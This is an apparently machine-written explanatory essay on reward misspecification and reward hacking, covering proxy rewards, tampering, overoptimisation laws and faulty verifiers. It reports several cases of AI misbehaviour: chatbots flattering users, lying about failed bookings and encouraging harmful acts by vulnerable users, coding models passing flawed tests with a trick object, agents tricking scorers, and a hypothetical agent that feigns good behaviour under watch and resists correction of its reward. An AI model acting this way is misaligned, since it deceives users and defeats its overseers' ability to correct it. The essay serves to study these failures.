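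*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) more directly addresses the choice of signals. At YouTube, an agent built on a language model searched among about 100 signals and combinations, including watch time and survey responses, for a reward that approximates users' long-term satisfaction. It added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with the site. In two weeks, it also found settings for four parameters that improved both overall and local measures, which people had failed to do in several months. A company with many users can measure the effect of such changes, but a personal assistant has only one user. A weighted sum of 100 signals has 100 unknown weights, so determining them without other knowledge would take at least 100 ratings, even if every rating were perfectly accurate. At one rating a month, collecting them would take more than eight years.

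### Would feedback correct a bad reward in time?

Silver and Sutton present the adjustable reward as a safety benefit. In a standard thought experiment, an agent told to maximise paperclip production might use up all the Earth's resources if its reward were fixed. They argue that signs of human concern would change an adjustable reward long before that, much as people revise the goals they set for one another when someone exploits them. An agent that learns from experience could also notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour. Experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow an AI system's self-improvement. They add that none of this guarantees perfect alignment, and that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

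Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement-learning agents safe motivations, objects that the proposal doesn't solve the alignment problem. He defines that problem as what code to write so that an AI system tries to do what its designers intend. He reads the upper level as a search over the weights on perhaps 100 measured signals, though he says he may have misread a brief description. He thinks every setting of those weights would be dangerous if a sufficiently capable agent maximised it, so a better way to choose among them would not help. For example, an agent whose only goal was to improve its user's heart rate might force the user to exercise.

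He also doubts that the upper level would keep its power to correct the agent. Developers today respond to bad behaviour by changing the reward and retraining, and Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. But an agent that plans well enough will treat a likely change to its reward as an obstacle to its current aims. It could behave well while people are watching and copy itself elsewhere, so that by the time people saw a reason for concern, they might no longer be able to act on it.

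His argument applies even if the agent doesn't care about the reward signal. In many reinforcement-learning systems, a learned value function scores a plan before the agent carries it out, and the reward arrives afterwards. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug. The drug would feel rewarding, and taking it would change what they want, but they judge the plan by what they value now. An agent could reject a correction to its reward on the same grounds. After most mistakes, the reward would update the value function, but that would be too late if the plan was to escape the developers' control.

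The evidence so far supports Silver and Sutton for weak agents whose mistakes do little harm. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, exploits did not last while people kept labelling, and refitting video world models helped correct errors that policies had exploited. In both cases, though, people could see the mistake and rerun the training. The agents also could not anticipate the correction, so the experiments can't test Byrnes's main claim.

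That claim rests on reasoning about agents that don't yet exist in the form he describes, and parts of it are stronger than his argument supports. Silver and Sutton's network takes the user's conversations as input as well as the sensor data, so it could in principle penalise forced exercise as soon as the user objected. It can therefore produce a wider range of rewards than 100 weights could, and Byrnes doesn't show that all of them are dangerous. But Silver and Sutton don't show that any of them is safe, or that slow adjustments based on satisfaction would find a safe one before an agent did something irreversible. This gap seems more serious, because they are proposing to build such agents.

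A cautious designer could combine the two approaches. The agent would learn from satisfaction where mistakes do little harm, and consider a broad range of rewards before doing anything it can't undo. If Alice flies every month, one wrong booking loses her a few dollars or hours and teaches the assistant something, so it's reasonable for the assistant to act first. It should ask before changing her medication. This would reduce the harm from honest mistakes about what she wants, but it wouldn't answer Byrnes. Comparing many rewards helps little if all of them are bad, and an agent that already resists correction has no reason to ask.

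## How can a combined reward be wrong?

The reward can be wrong even when the person, the sensor and the simulator all agree about an attempt. Suppose the middle drawer holds wine glasses. The camera can't see inside it, the sensor measures only how far it opens, and the simulated drawer is empty. A robot that yanks the drawer open and smashes the glasses gets the highest score from all three.

This mismatch between the reward and the true objective is an example of misspecification. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it does not rank behaviours in the same order as the true objective. Here a careful pull and a violent one earn the same reward, although any user would prefer the careful one. The mismatch exists as soon as the designers choose the reward, even if no robot ever breaks a glass.

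### Four kinds of mistake

The glasses are an omitted concern. Reweighting the three signals can't help, because none of them changes when glasses break. The designers need another source of evidence, such as a microphone or a person who looks inside the drawer afterwards.

Suppose a robot's reward subtracts 2 points for each broken glass and adds 1 point for each second the robot saves. A violent pull that saves three seconds and breaks one glass gains a point overall. Both signals are accurate, but the reward gives too little weight to broken glass. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this misweighting and gives an example from traffic control. The true reward there combines commuting time with acceleration, which affects carbon emissions, and a proxy reward can include both but get their relative importance wrong.

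A measurement is faulty if it uses the wrong quantity to represent something people care about. Suppose a sensor is meant to check whether a robot has opened a drawer, but it measures the distance between the front of the drawer and a post behind the cabinet. The robot can pass the test with the drawer shut by dragging the whole cabinet forward far enough. Recalibrating the sensor won't help, because it already measures that distance correctly.

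A signal that works in one setting can also mislead in another. Opening a drawer by 54 mm may be enough to show that a robot can work the drawers of a test cabinet, but in a kitchen, that gap is too small to take out a saucepan. A related mistake is to measure the right thing in too few places. In the traffic example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

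The researchers behind the traffic example trained agents on faulty proxy rewards and scored them on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* reports that the proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine cases. A misspecified reward can therefore cause bad behaviour, but doesn't always.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* also gives a formal test. Let J₁(π) be the expected true return of a policy π, and let J₂(π) be its expected proxy return. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include some pair π and π′ for which

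J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π would raise the proxy and lower the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for opening the drawer gently, 0.4 for opening it but scratching the front, and 0 for leaving it shut. A proxy that assigns these behaviours 1, 0.8 and 0 ranks all three correctly. A policy that always scratches the front has a true return of 0.4 and a proxy return of 0.8. Another policy opens the drawer gently in six attempts out of ten and leaves it shut in the rest, so it averages 0.6 on both measures. The policy that always scratches has the higher proxy return but the lower true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

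Lowering the proxy score for a scratch would fix this only if the designers set it to exactly 0.4, the true value. With any other score, some mixture of gentle openings and failures will have a value between the proxy score and the true one, and the proxy will rank that mixture wrongly against a scratch. For example, if the proxy gave a scratch 0.5, a policy that opened the drawer gently 45% of the time and otherwise failed would be better than one that always left a scratch, but the proxy would score it lower.

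The paper's main theorem extends this reasoning to any environment with finitely many states and actions. It applies whenever the available policies include some policy and every small variation in its action probabilities. An unhackable proxy must then rank all available policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards treats them all as equal. This result still holds when considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

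A proxy can be unhackable if the policies are limited to a finite list. For example, if the robot must choose one of the three behaviours and stick to it, a sensor that gives 1, 1 and 0 is unhackable. It gives a gentle opening and a scratch the same score, but it never scores the worse of two behaviours higher. The paper claimed that such a proxy exists for any finite list with at least two distinct policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions to exclude lists of only two policies. With two policies of unequal value, a proxy that doesn't treat them as equal can only agree with the true ranking or reverse it.

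That paper also proves a similar impossibility result for learned world models, but gives no matching guarantee for finite lists of policies. This is a problem for rewards based on simulated outcomes, because limiting the robot to a short list of policies may not make an imperfect simulator safe to optimise against.

The theorem also applies when several signals are merged, because the merged score is still one reward. Adding a source may correct many of the pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, but correcting all of them would require a perfect match with the true ranking. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the Robometer reward model scored opening the upper drawer as highly as opening the middle one. It would therefore rank a policy that always opens the upper drawer above one that opens the middle drawer nine times in ten and otherwise fails. A sensor on the middle drawer would correct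 that ranking, but it wouldn't correct one that depends on scratches.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* acknowledges that its definition is strict. The definition counts pairs of policies that training may never reach. For example, one policy might have a dishwashing robot neglect the dishes but happen to solve climate change. A proxy can therefore be hackable without leading to hacking. The paper still concludes that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommends using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

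*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the policy the developers started from. The proxy in the scratch example is not hackable by this standard, since the policy with the highest proxy return always opens the drawer gently. But training often stops short of the maximum. If gentle opening is hard to learn reliably, a robot that starts with six gentle openings in ten could end up scratching every time. Its proxy return would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 while its true return fell from 0.6 to 0.4. The looser definition would miss this failure, so designers have good reason to take the strict one seriously even though it often raises false alarms.

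### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT used at the time. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

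OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For one ChatGPT update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

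Changes to a combined reward can pass individual tests and still fail in combination. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a candid one, and signals that favour agreement score it 0.5 above. If one change moves 20% of the total weight from the primary signal to those signals, the candid answer still scores higher by 0.14 (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). A second change of the same size would also pass if tested alone, but with both in place the flattering answer scores higher by 0.02 (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3).

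OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran the model on prepared test questions, generally looked good, but none that it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

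The A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward because both used some of the same evidence. The tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, patterns of use, and which answers users preferred. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during the test too.

On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems of this kind, even when A/B tests look good.

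This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The account doesn't give the weights of the reward signals or describe an experiment that removed one change at a time. It is strong evidence that a combined reward and its usual tests can fail together, but the missing details make it weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal was the main cause.

### Why ChatGPT talked about goblins

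A year later, OpenAI traced its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors to a single reward. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1 and "gremlin" 52% more common, though this didn't seem alarming at the time.

After GPT-5.4, the increase was larger, and OpenAI found that the creatures appeared mostly when users chose ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

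The developers then audited the rewards by comparing answers to the same task with and without the word "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with either word higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure doesn't measure how much higher those scores were.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model's instructions asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of creatures became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. It adds that the habit can reinforce itself, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as training examples, so a word rewarded in one round can appear in the examples for the next. OpenAI searched the examples used for GPT-5.5 and found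 many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

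The case shows a limit of rewards that depend on context. A gate can ensure that a signal counts only for certain instructions, but the same network responds to every instruction, so behaviour learned in one context may appear in others. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. A tendency to overstate confidence could spread in the same way and would be harder to detect, because no single word identifies it.

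### Changing the signal instead of the outcome

An agent may also be able to earn undeserved reward by interfering with the signals themselves. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish interference with the reward function, the program that calculates the reward, from interference with the information that function receives.

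| Name | What the agent does | Drawer robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Finds behaviour that the reward function overrates | Yanks the drawer and breaks glasses that no source can detect |
| Input tampering | Alters the information that the reward function receives | Holds a photograph of an open drawer in front of the camera |
| Reward-function tampering | Changes the program that calculates the reward | Lowers the 54 mm threshold to zero |
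| Feedback tampering, a form of reward-function tampering | Influences the feedback that trains or updates the reward function | Avoids the person who would correct its reward |

The boundaries depend on what the designers intended. When the robot drags the cabinet forward, the sensor still measures distance correctly, but the distance no longer shows whether the drawer is open. Everitt and colleagues would count this as input tampering if the designers assumed the cabinet would stay put.

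An agent doesn't need a special desire to cheat in order to tamper. It only has to be able to alter the signal, and the alteration has to increase its reward. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

R = a · (diamonds in the goal) + b · (rocks in the goal)

The designers want to reward diamonds (a = 1) and penalize rocks (b = −1), but the program starts by rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both settings. Two other squares let the agent switch each setting between −1 and 1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent gets the most reward by setting both to 1 and collecting all the rocks and diamonds.

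One remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that changing the settings gains it nothing by itself. But an agent that foresees a correction has a reason to prevent it, as in Steven Byrnes's objection to adjustable rewards. In the example, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues' alternative is an agent that plans as if its current reward function would control all its future actions. That agent has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and in the example it ends up collecting diamonds.

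One proposed solution to input tampering is to calculate the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that tapes pictures of diamonds over its camera can still work out where the real diamonds are. The reward function would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, which may be very difficult with a large neural network.

These remedies remove particular motives for tampering only under certain assumptions, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also don't show how to write a good reward. Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents at the time were mostly unable to tamper seriously, but that is no longer a safe assumption. In July 2026, OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research summarised in *Brief independent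 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

### Working on the user

When the reward comes from people's ratings, an agent can raise it by changing what people believe. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to do this. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations.

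In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, question whether the trip was a good idea, or carry on as if nothing had happened. A rating made after the user discovered the truth, as in hindsight simulation, would have penalised the lie.

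In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the chatbot's lie tampers with the information the reward is based on if the user's rating is itself the reward, and with the feedback if the rating is used to train a reward model.

In another task, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds. Real users wouldn't all respond this way, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

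Some invented ratings show why such a small group can matter. Suppose the vulnerable 2% rate honest advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9, and everyone else rates honest advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.1. The average reward is 0.790 if everyone gets honest advice, 0.116 if everyone gets encouragement, and 0.802 if only the vulnerable users get encouragement and the rest get honest advice. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the 0.012 gain from targeting the vulnerable users, but no part of the reward penalizes the targeting.

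Standard safety tests didn't detect the problem either. Even when all users rewarded bad behaviour, training often didn't change the chatbot's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The harmful behaviour barely declined, but the chatbot scored better on the standard tests, so this remedy could make developers more confident without making users safer.

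They also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded to deceptively steering users away from booking at all, which the filter was worse at recognising. The filter added another source of judgement to the users' feedback, and the chatbot learned behaviour that passed the filter and still pleased users.

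The researchers also let the chatbot write private reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so reading the reasoning might not reveal a plan to deceive. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The experiments involved no real users and used models that are small by current standards, and the researchers concede that one of their other tasks was unrealistic. The results show that ordinary training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but not how often commercial chatbots manipulate people. Training on paid raters' judgments carries less of this risk, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

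### Fooling the test program

Programs that check results have weaknesses too. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three loopholes, one of which let a program pass without solving the problem by returning a special object that counted as equal to any expected answer. A complete set of tests measured the true result but didn't affect training.

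In the main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. The model's written reasoning also changed. In one example, it first solved a sorting problem honestly, but later used the special object and called this a valid solution. By step 140, it wrote that its program didn't sort the list but that the tests would accept it.

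The researchers tested what the model had learned by asking it at successive stages whether a given program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why the two might differ. The model first became better at judging correctness, then at predicting the test results, and then at explaining how to exploit the tests. All three abilities improved before cheating became common. Two other language models scored the answers, and people checked samples of the scores.

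When the researchers closed some loopholes, the model moved to the remaining ones. When they switched to the complete tests as the reward, the model cheated less but could still explain how to cheat. It quickly began cheating again when they brought back the flawed tests. Correcting a reward may therefore change what a model does without removing what the faulty reward taught it.

The effects may also extend beyond the original task. Beigi and colleagues cite several studies, including one that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, as evidence that training on exploitable coding tasks can lead models to sabotage work, invent goals and fake good behaviour on unrelated tasks. In their own experiments, a model also misbehaved more on other tasks at the stages of training when it understood the loopholes better. That correlation alone is weak evidence of cause, since both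 could simply increase as training goes on.

Developers can find and repair faulty rewards. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misconduct. But it also says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

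## What happens as an agent optimises the reward harder?

Training on a flawed reward can help for a while. In Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment, true performance improved before it collapsed, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would have kept a much better model. But most developers can watch only the proxy reward, which keeps rising after true performance starts to fall. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues use the term "optimisation amplification" for the way strong optimisation turns small errors in a proxy into systematic exploitation.

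### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers had often seen this pattern, but measuring it precisely takes many true scores, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model, whose score was the proxy reward, and checked the results with the gold model, whose score stood in for the true objective.

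The experiments used reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs, and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, so a larger n means harder optimisation.

In both cases, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence, to measure how far the answers had moved from the initial policy's. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4.

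Two formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from the initial policy's average:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β how quickly the gains wear off. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, not from a theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data with n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

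### Finding the peak

At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling this gives

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

and for reinforcement learning

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

The table works through one invented example of each. The constants differ, so the columns don't show which method is better.

| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 1, β = 0.4) |
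|---|---|---|
| Peak | d = 2.5 | d = 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 20 |
| True score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Whole gain lost | d = 5 | d = 12.2 |

In the first column, the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Nobody would sample enough answers to lose the whole gain, since that would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced.

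The second curve is fairly flat around its peak. Stopping anywhere between d = 3 and d = 6 keeps at least 93% of the best score, so in this example a developer needs only a rough idea of when to stop.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of reward model, while β fell as the model grew. Small changes in β have a large effect because β appears inside an exponential. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the best true score from 1.79 to 3.1.

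More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times was no better than training on them once. But developers can't always choose a larger model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that reward models usually start from large pretrained language models, which limits how much they can be scaled up.

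Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes and found that size had little effect on over-optimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, so it helped no more than stopping training early. This result may depend heavily on the training settings.

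They also warn against using d to compare optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score.

Their formula also suggests how much fresh feedback could help. If developers divide training into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the predicted true score rises by β · d · log k. In the example, four stages would add about 2.5 at d = 4.5. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances from each stage add up. They tested neither assumption. Still, the prediction fits the Atari experiments, where continued labelling kept exploits from lasting.

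Methods without a separate reward model show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied three methods that adjust a language model directly from people's comparisons, with GPT-4 judging the resulting summaries. When the settings allowed a large KL divergence, quality usually peaked after a quarter of the training data and then fell. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

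Here, larger policies over-optimised less. This need not contradict the earlier result, because these methods use one network as both policy and reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Gao and colleagues measured how a small reward model departs from a large one, so all these curves leave out any difference between the large model and what people want.

### How much of a gain is real?

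Part of any gain in a noisy score is luck. If a developer picks the rollouts with the highest proxy scores, some are good and others merely have a favourable error. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that the share of the selected gain that is real is then

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of error)

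If both variances are 1, the share is one half, so a rollout that scores 4 points above average is expected to be 2 points better than average.

Averaging several signals reduces the error. If the errors of k signals each have variance 1 and pairwise correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. This gives the following shares.

| Signals averaged | Error variance | Share of the gain that is real |
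|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Three, independent errors | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Three, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Any number, errors correlated at 0.8 | at least 0.80 | at most 0.56 |

Adding two signals with independent errors cuts the wasted share from a half to a quarter. If the new signals mostly have the same errors as the first, adding two makes almost no difference, and even a hundred wouldn't help much.

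The calculation assumes that every signal measures the same true quality equally well, and that errors are unrelated to a rollout's true quality. It also assumes that the correlation stays fixed during training, which is doubtful. Errors that cancel don't raise the average, so training favours rollouts on which several signals are wrong in the same direction. Signals that look independent on the initial policy's behaviour may still share a mistake that the agent finds later in training.

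Checking for this gets harder as the policy improves. Once a policy has mastered a requirement, few of its failures involve that requirement. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that a common check on that requirement's verifier then becomes uninformative.

Under these assumptions, luck alone can't explain over-optimisation, because the true score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Once the policy writes far longer answers than any in the data, extra length may no longer help, but the reward model still rewards it.

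### When rare errors are enormous

Very large errors are almost impossible in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. A KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the reward model gives one in a billion of the initial policy's rollouts 1,000 points too many. A new policy that produces such a rollout once in 200 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, gains 5 points of average proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is 0.07. If one rollout in 10¹⁸ gets a million points too many, a policy that produces such a rollout once in 200,000 attempts gains the same 5 points with a divergence of 0.00014. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 1,000 points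 would be so improbable that producing one in 200 attempts would require a divergence of about 2,500.

When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies barely diverge from the initial policy and get an enormous proxy reward, but no more true reward than the initial policy gets. The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them.

Averaging the signals gives little protection against a very large error in one of them. If one of three signals is wrong by 1,000 points, the average is still wrong by 333. Keeping every signal between 0 and 1 removes the problem, but Kwa and colleagues caution that it can also distort a reward. For example, a trading agent whose reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss has no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses. In a combined reward, unbounded quantities from a simulator are probably the most likely source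 of very large errors, because a fault in a physics engine can give an object an absurdly high speed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if true reward has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed (extreme values are very rare) and independent of true quality. The result can fail without independence. In one of their examples, true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact except for answers within 1 point of average quality, which get random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The average error is zero at every level of quality, but more than 99% of the answers that score above 4 come from this middle group and have large positive errors. The average quality of answers scoring above a threshold never exceeds 1, however high the threshold is.

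To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two openly available reward models for language. Scores for 16,000 answers from an ordinary chatbot looked light-tailed. They also searched for nonsense text that scored very highly. A chatbot that gave the highest-scoring text they found as 1% of its answers would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. This is fairly good evidence that these models have no enormous errors that are easy to find, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. If reward models are usually light-tailed, the falling curves need another explanation. The researchers suggest that errors depend on quality, so answers that exploit the reward model may also be worse in themselves.

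### Two rewards that stop being useful at different points

When a reward has several components, each may stop being a useful guide at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One component measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. A combination of other automatic measures stood in for human judgement.

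The researchers first trained the model on each reward separately. Both times, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward value where quality peaks the proxy point. They then fitted a surface for quality as a function of both rewards, and its peak was not at the two separate proxy points. They attribute this to correlation between the rewards, since training on one also changes the other. However, they didn't vary the correlation, so the experiment is better evidence that the peak moves than that correlation is the cause.

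Their remedy uses limits to set the weights. The policy stays as close as it can to the initial one while each reward reaches its own target θᵢ:

minimise KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[rᵢ] = θᵢ for every reward i

The algorithm adjusts each reward's weight during training, as with the limit on the drawer sensor. Here the weight can also become negative, so the policy loses reward for overshooting.

This method gave better text than the best fixed weights from ten runs. It was also more stable when the researchers trained three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, and targets from the joint surface worked better than targets from the separate proxy points.

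Finding the targets requires some access to the true objective, which is an obvious weakness. A version that searched for the targets during a single run used less computation but still needed regular quality checks. The experiments also involved only two rewards, one small model and no human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and uses the most cautious of several estimated targets.

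### Seven ways to damage a verifier

Newer experiments can measure the true reward exactly instead of relying on a gold model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used sets of rules that allow or block requests, such as an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, and there are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features justify each decision. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain the decisions. Its true score was high if it cited all the features that mattered and no others.

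The researchers then damaged the verifier in seven ways and trained the model on each version. The average true score was 0.73 before training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training runs. The researchers measured the verifiers' own scores during training and the true scores in a separate final test, so the two columns differ slightly even for the exact verifier.

| Verifier used as the reward | Its own final score | Final true score |
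|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to justify the decision | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only that the relevant features appear | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.84, 0.81 |
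| Lacks one of the rules | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| A language model extracts the cited features | 1.00 | 0.87 |

A verifier's own score was a very poor guide to the trained model's true score. Two verifiers' scores ended at 1.00, but the models trained on them had true scores of 0.69 and 0.87. The verifier that lacked a rule gave a low score and still trained the model well. Its scores were too low, but it mostly ranked the explanations correctly, and the ranking matters most when training compares attempts with one another.

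The second and third verifiers didn't penalise irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite more of them. In one example it cited eight features when only three mattered. Almost every explanation already stated the right decision, so the verifier that checked only the decision gave all attempts the same score, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple relation to the loss of true reward, compared with training on the exact verifier:

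loss ≈ b · s · u

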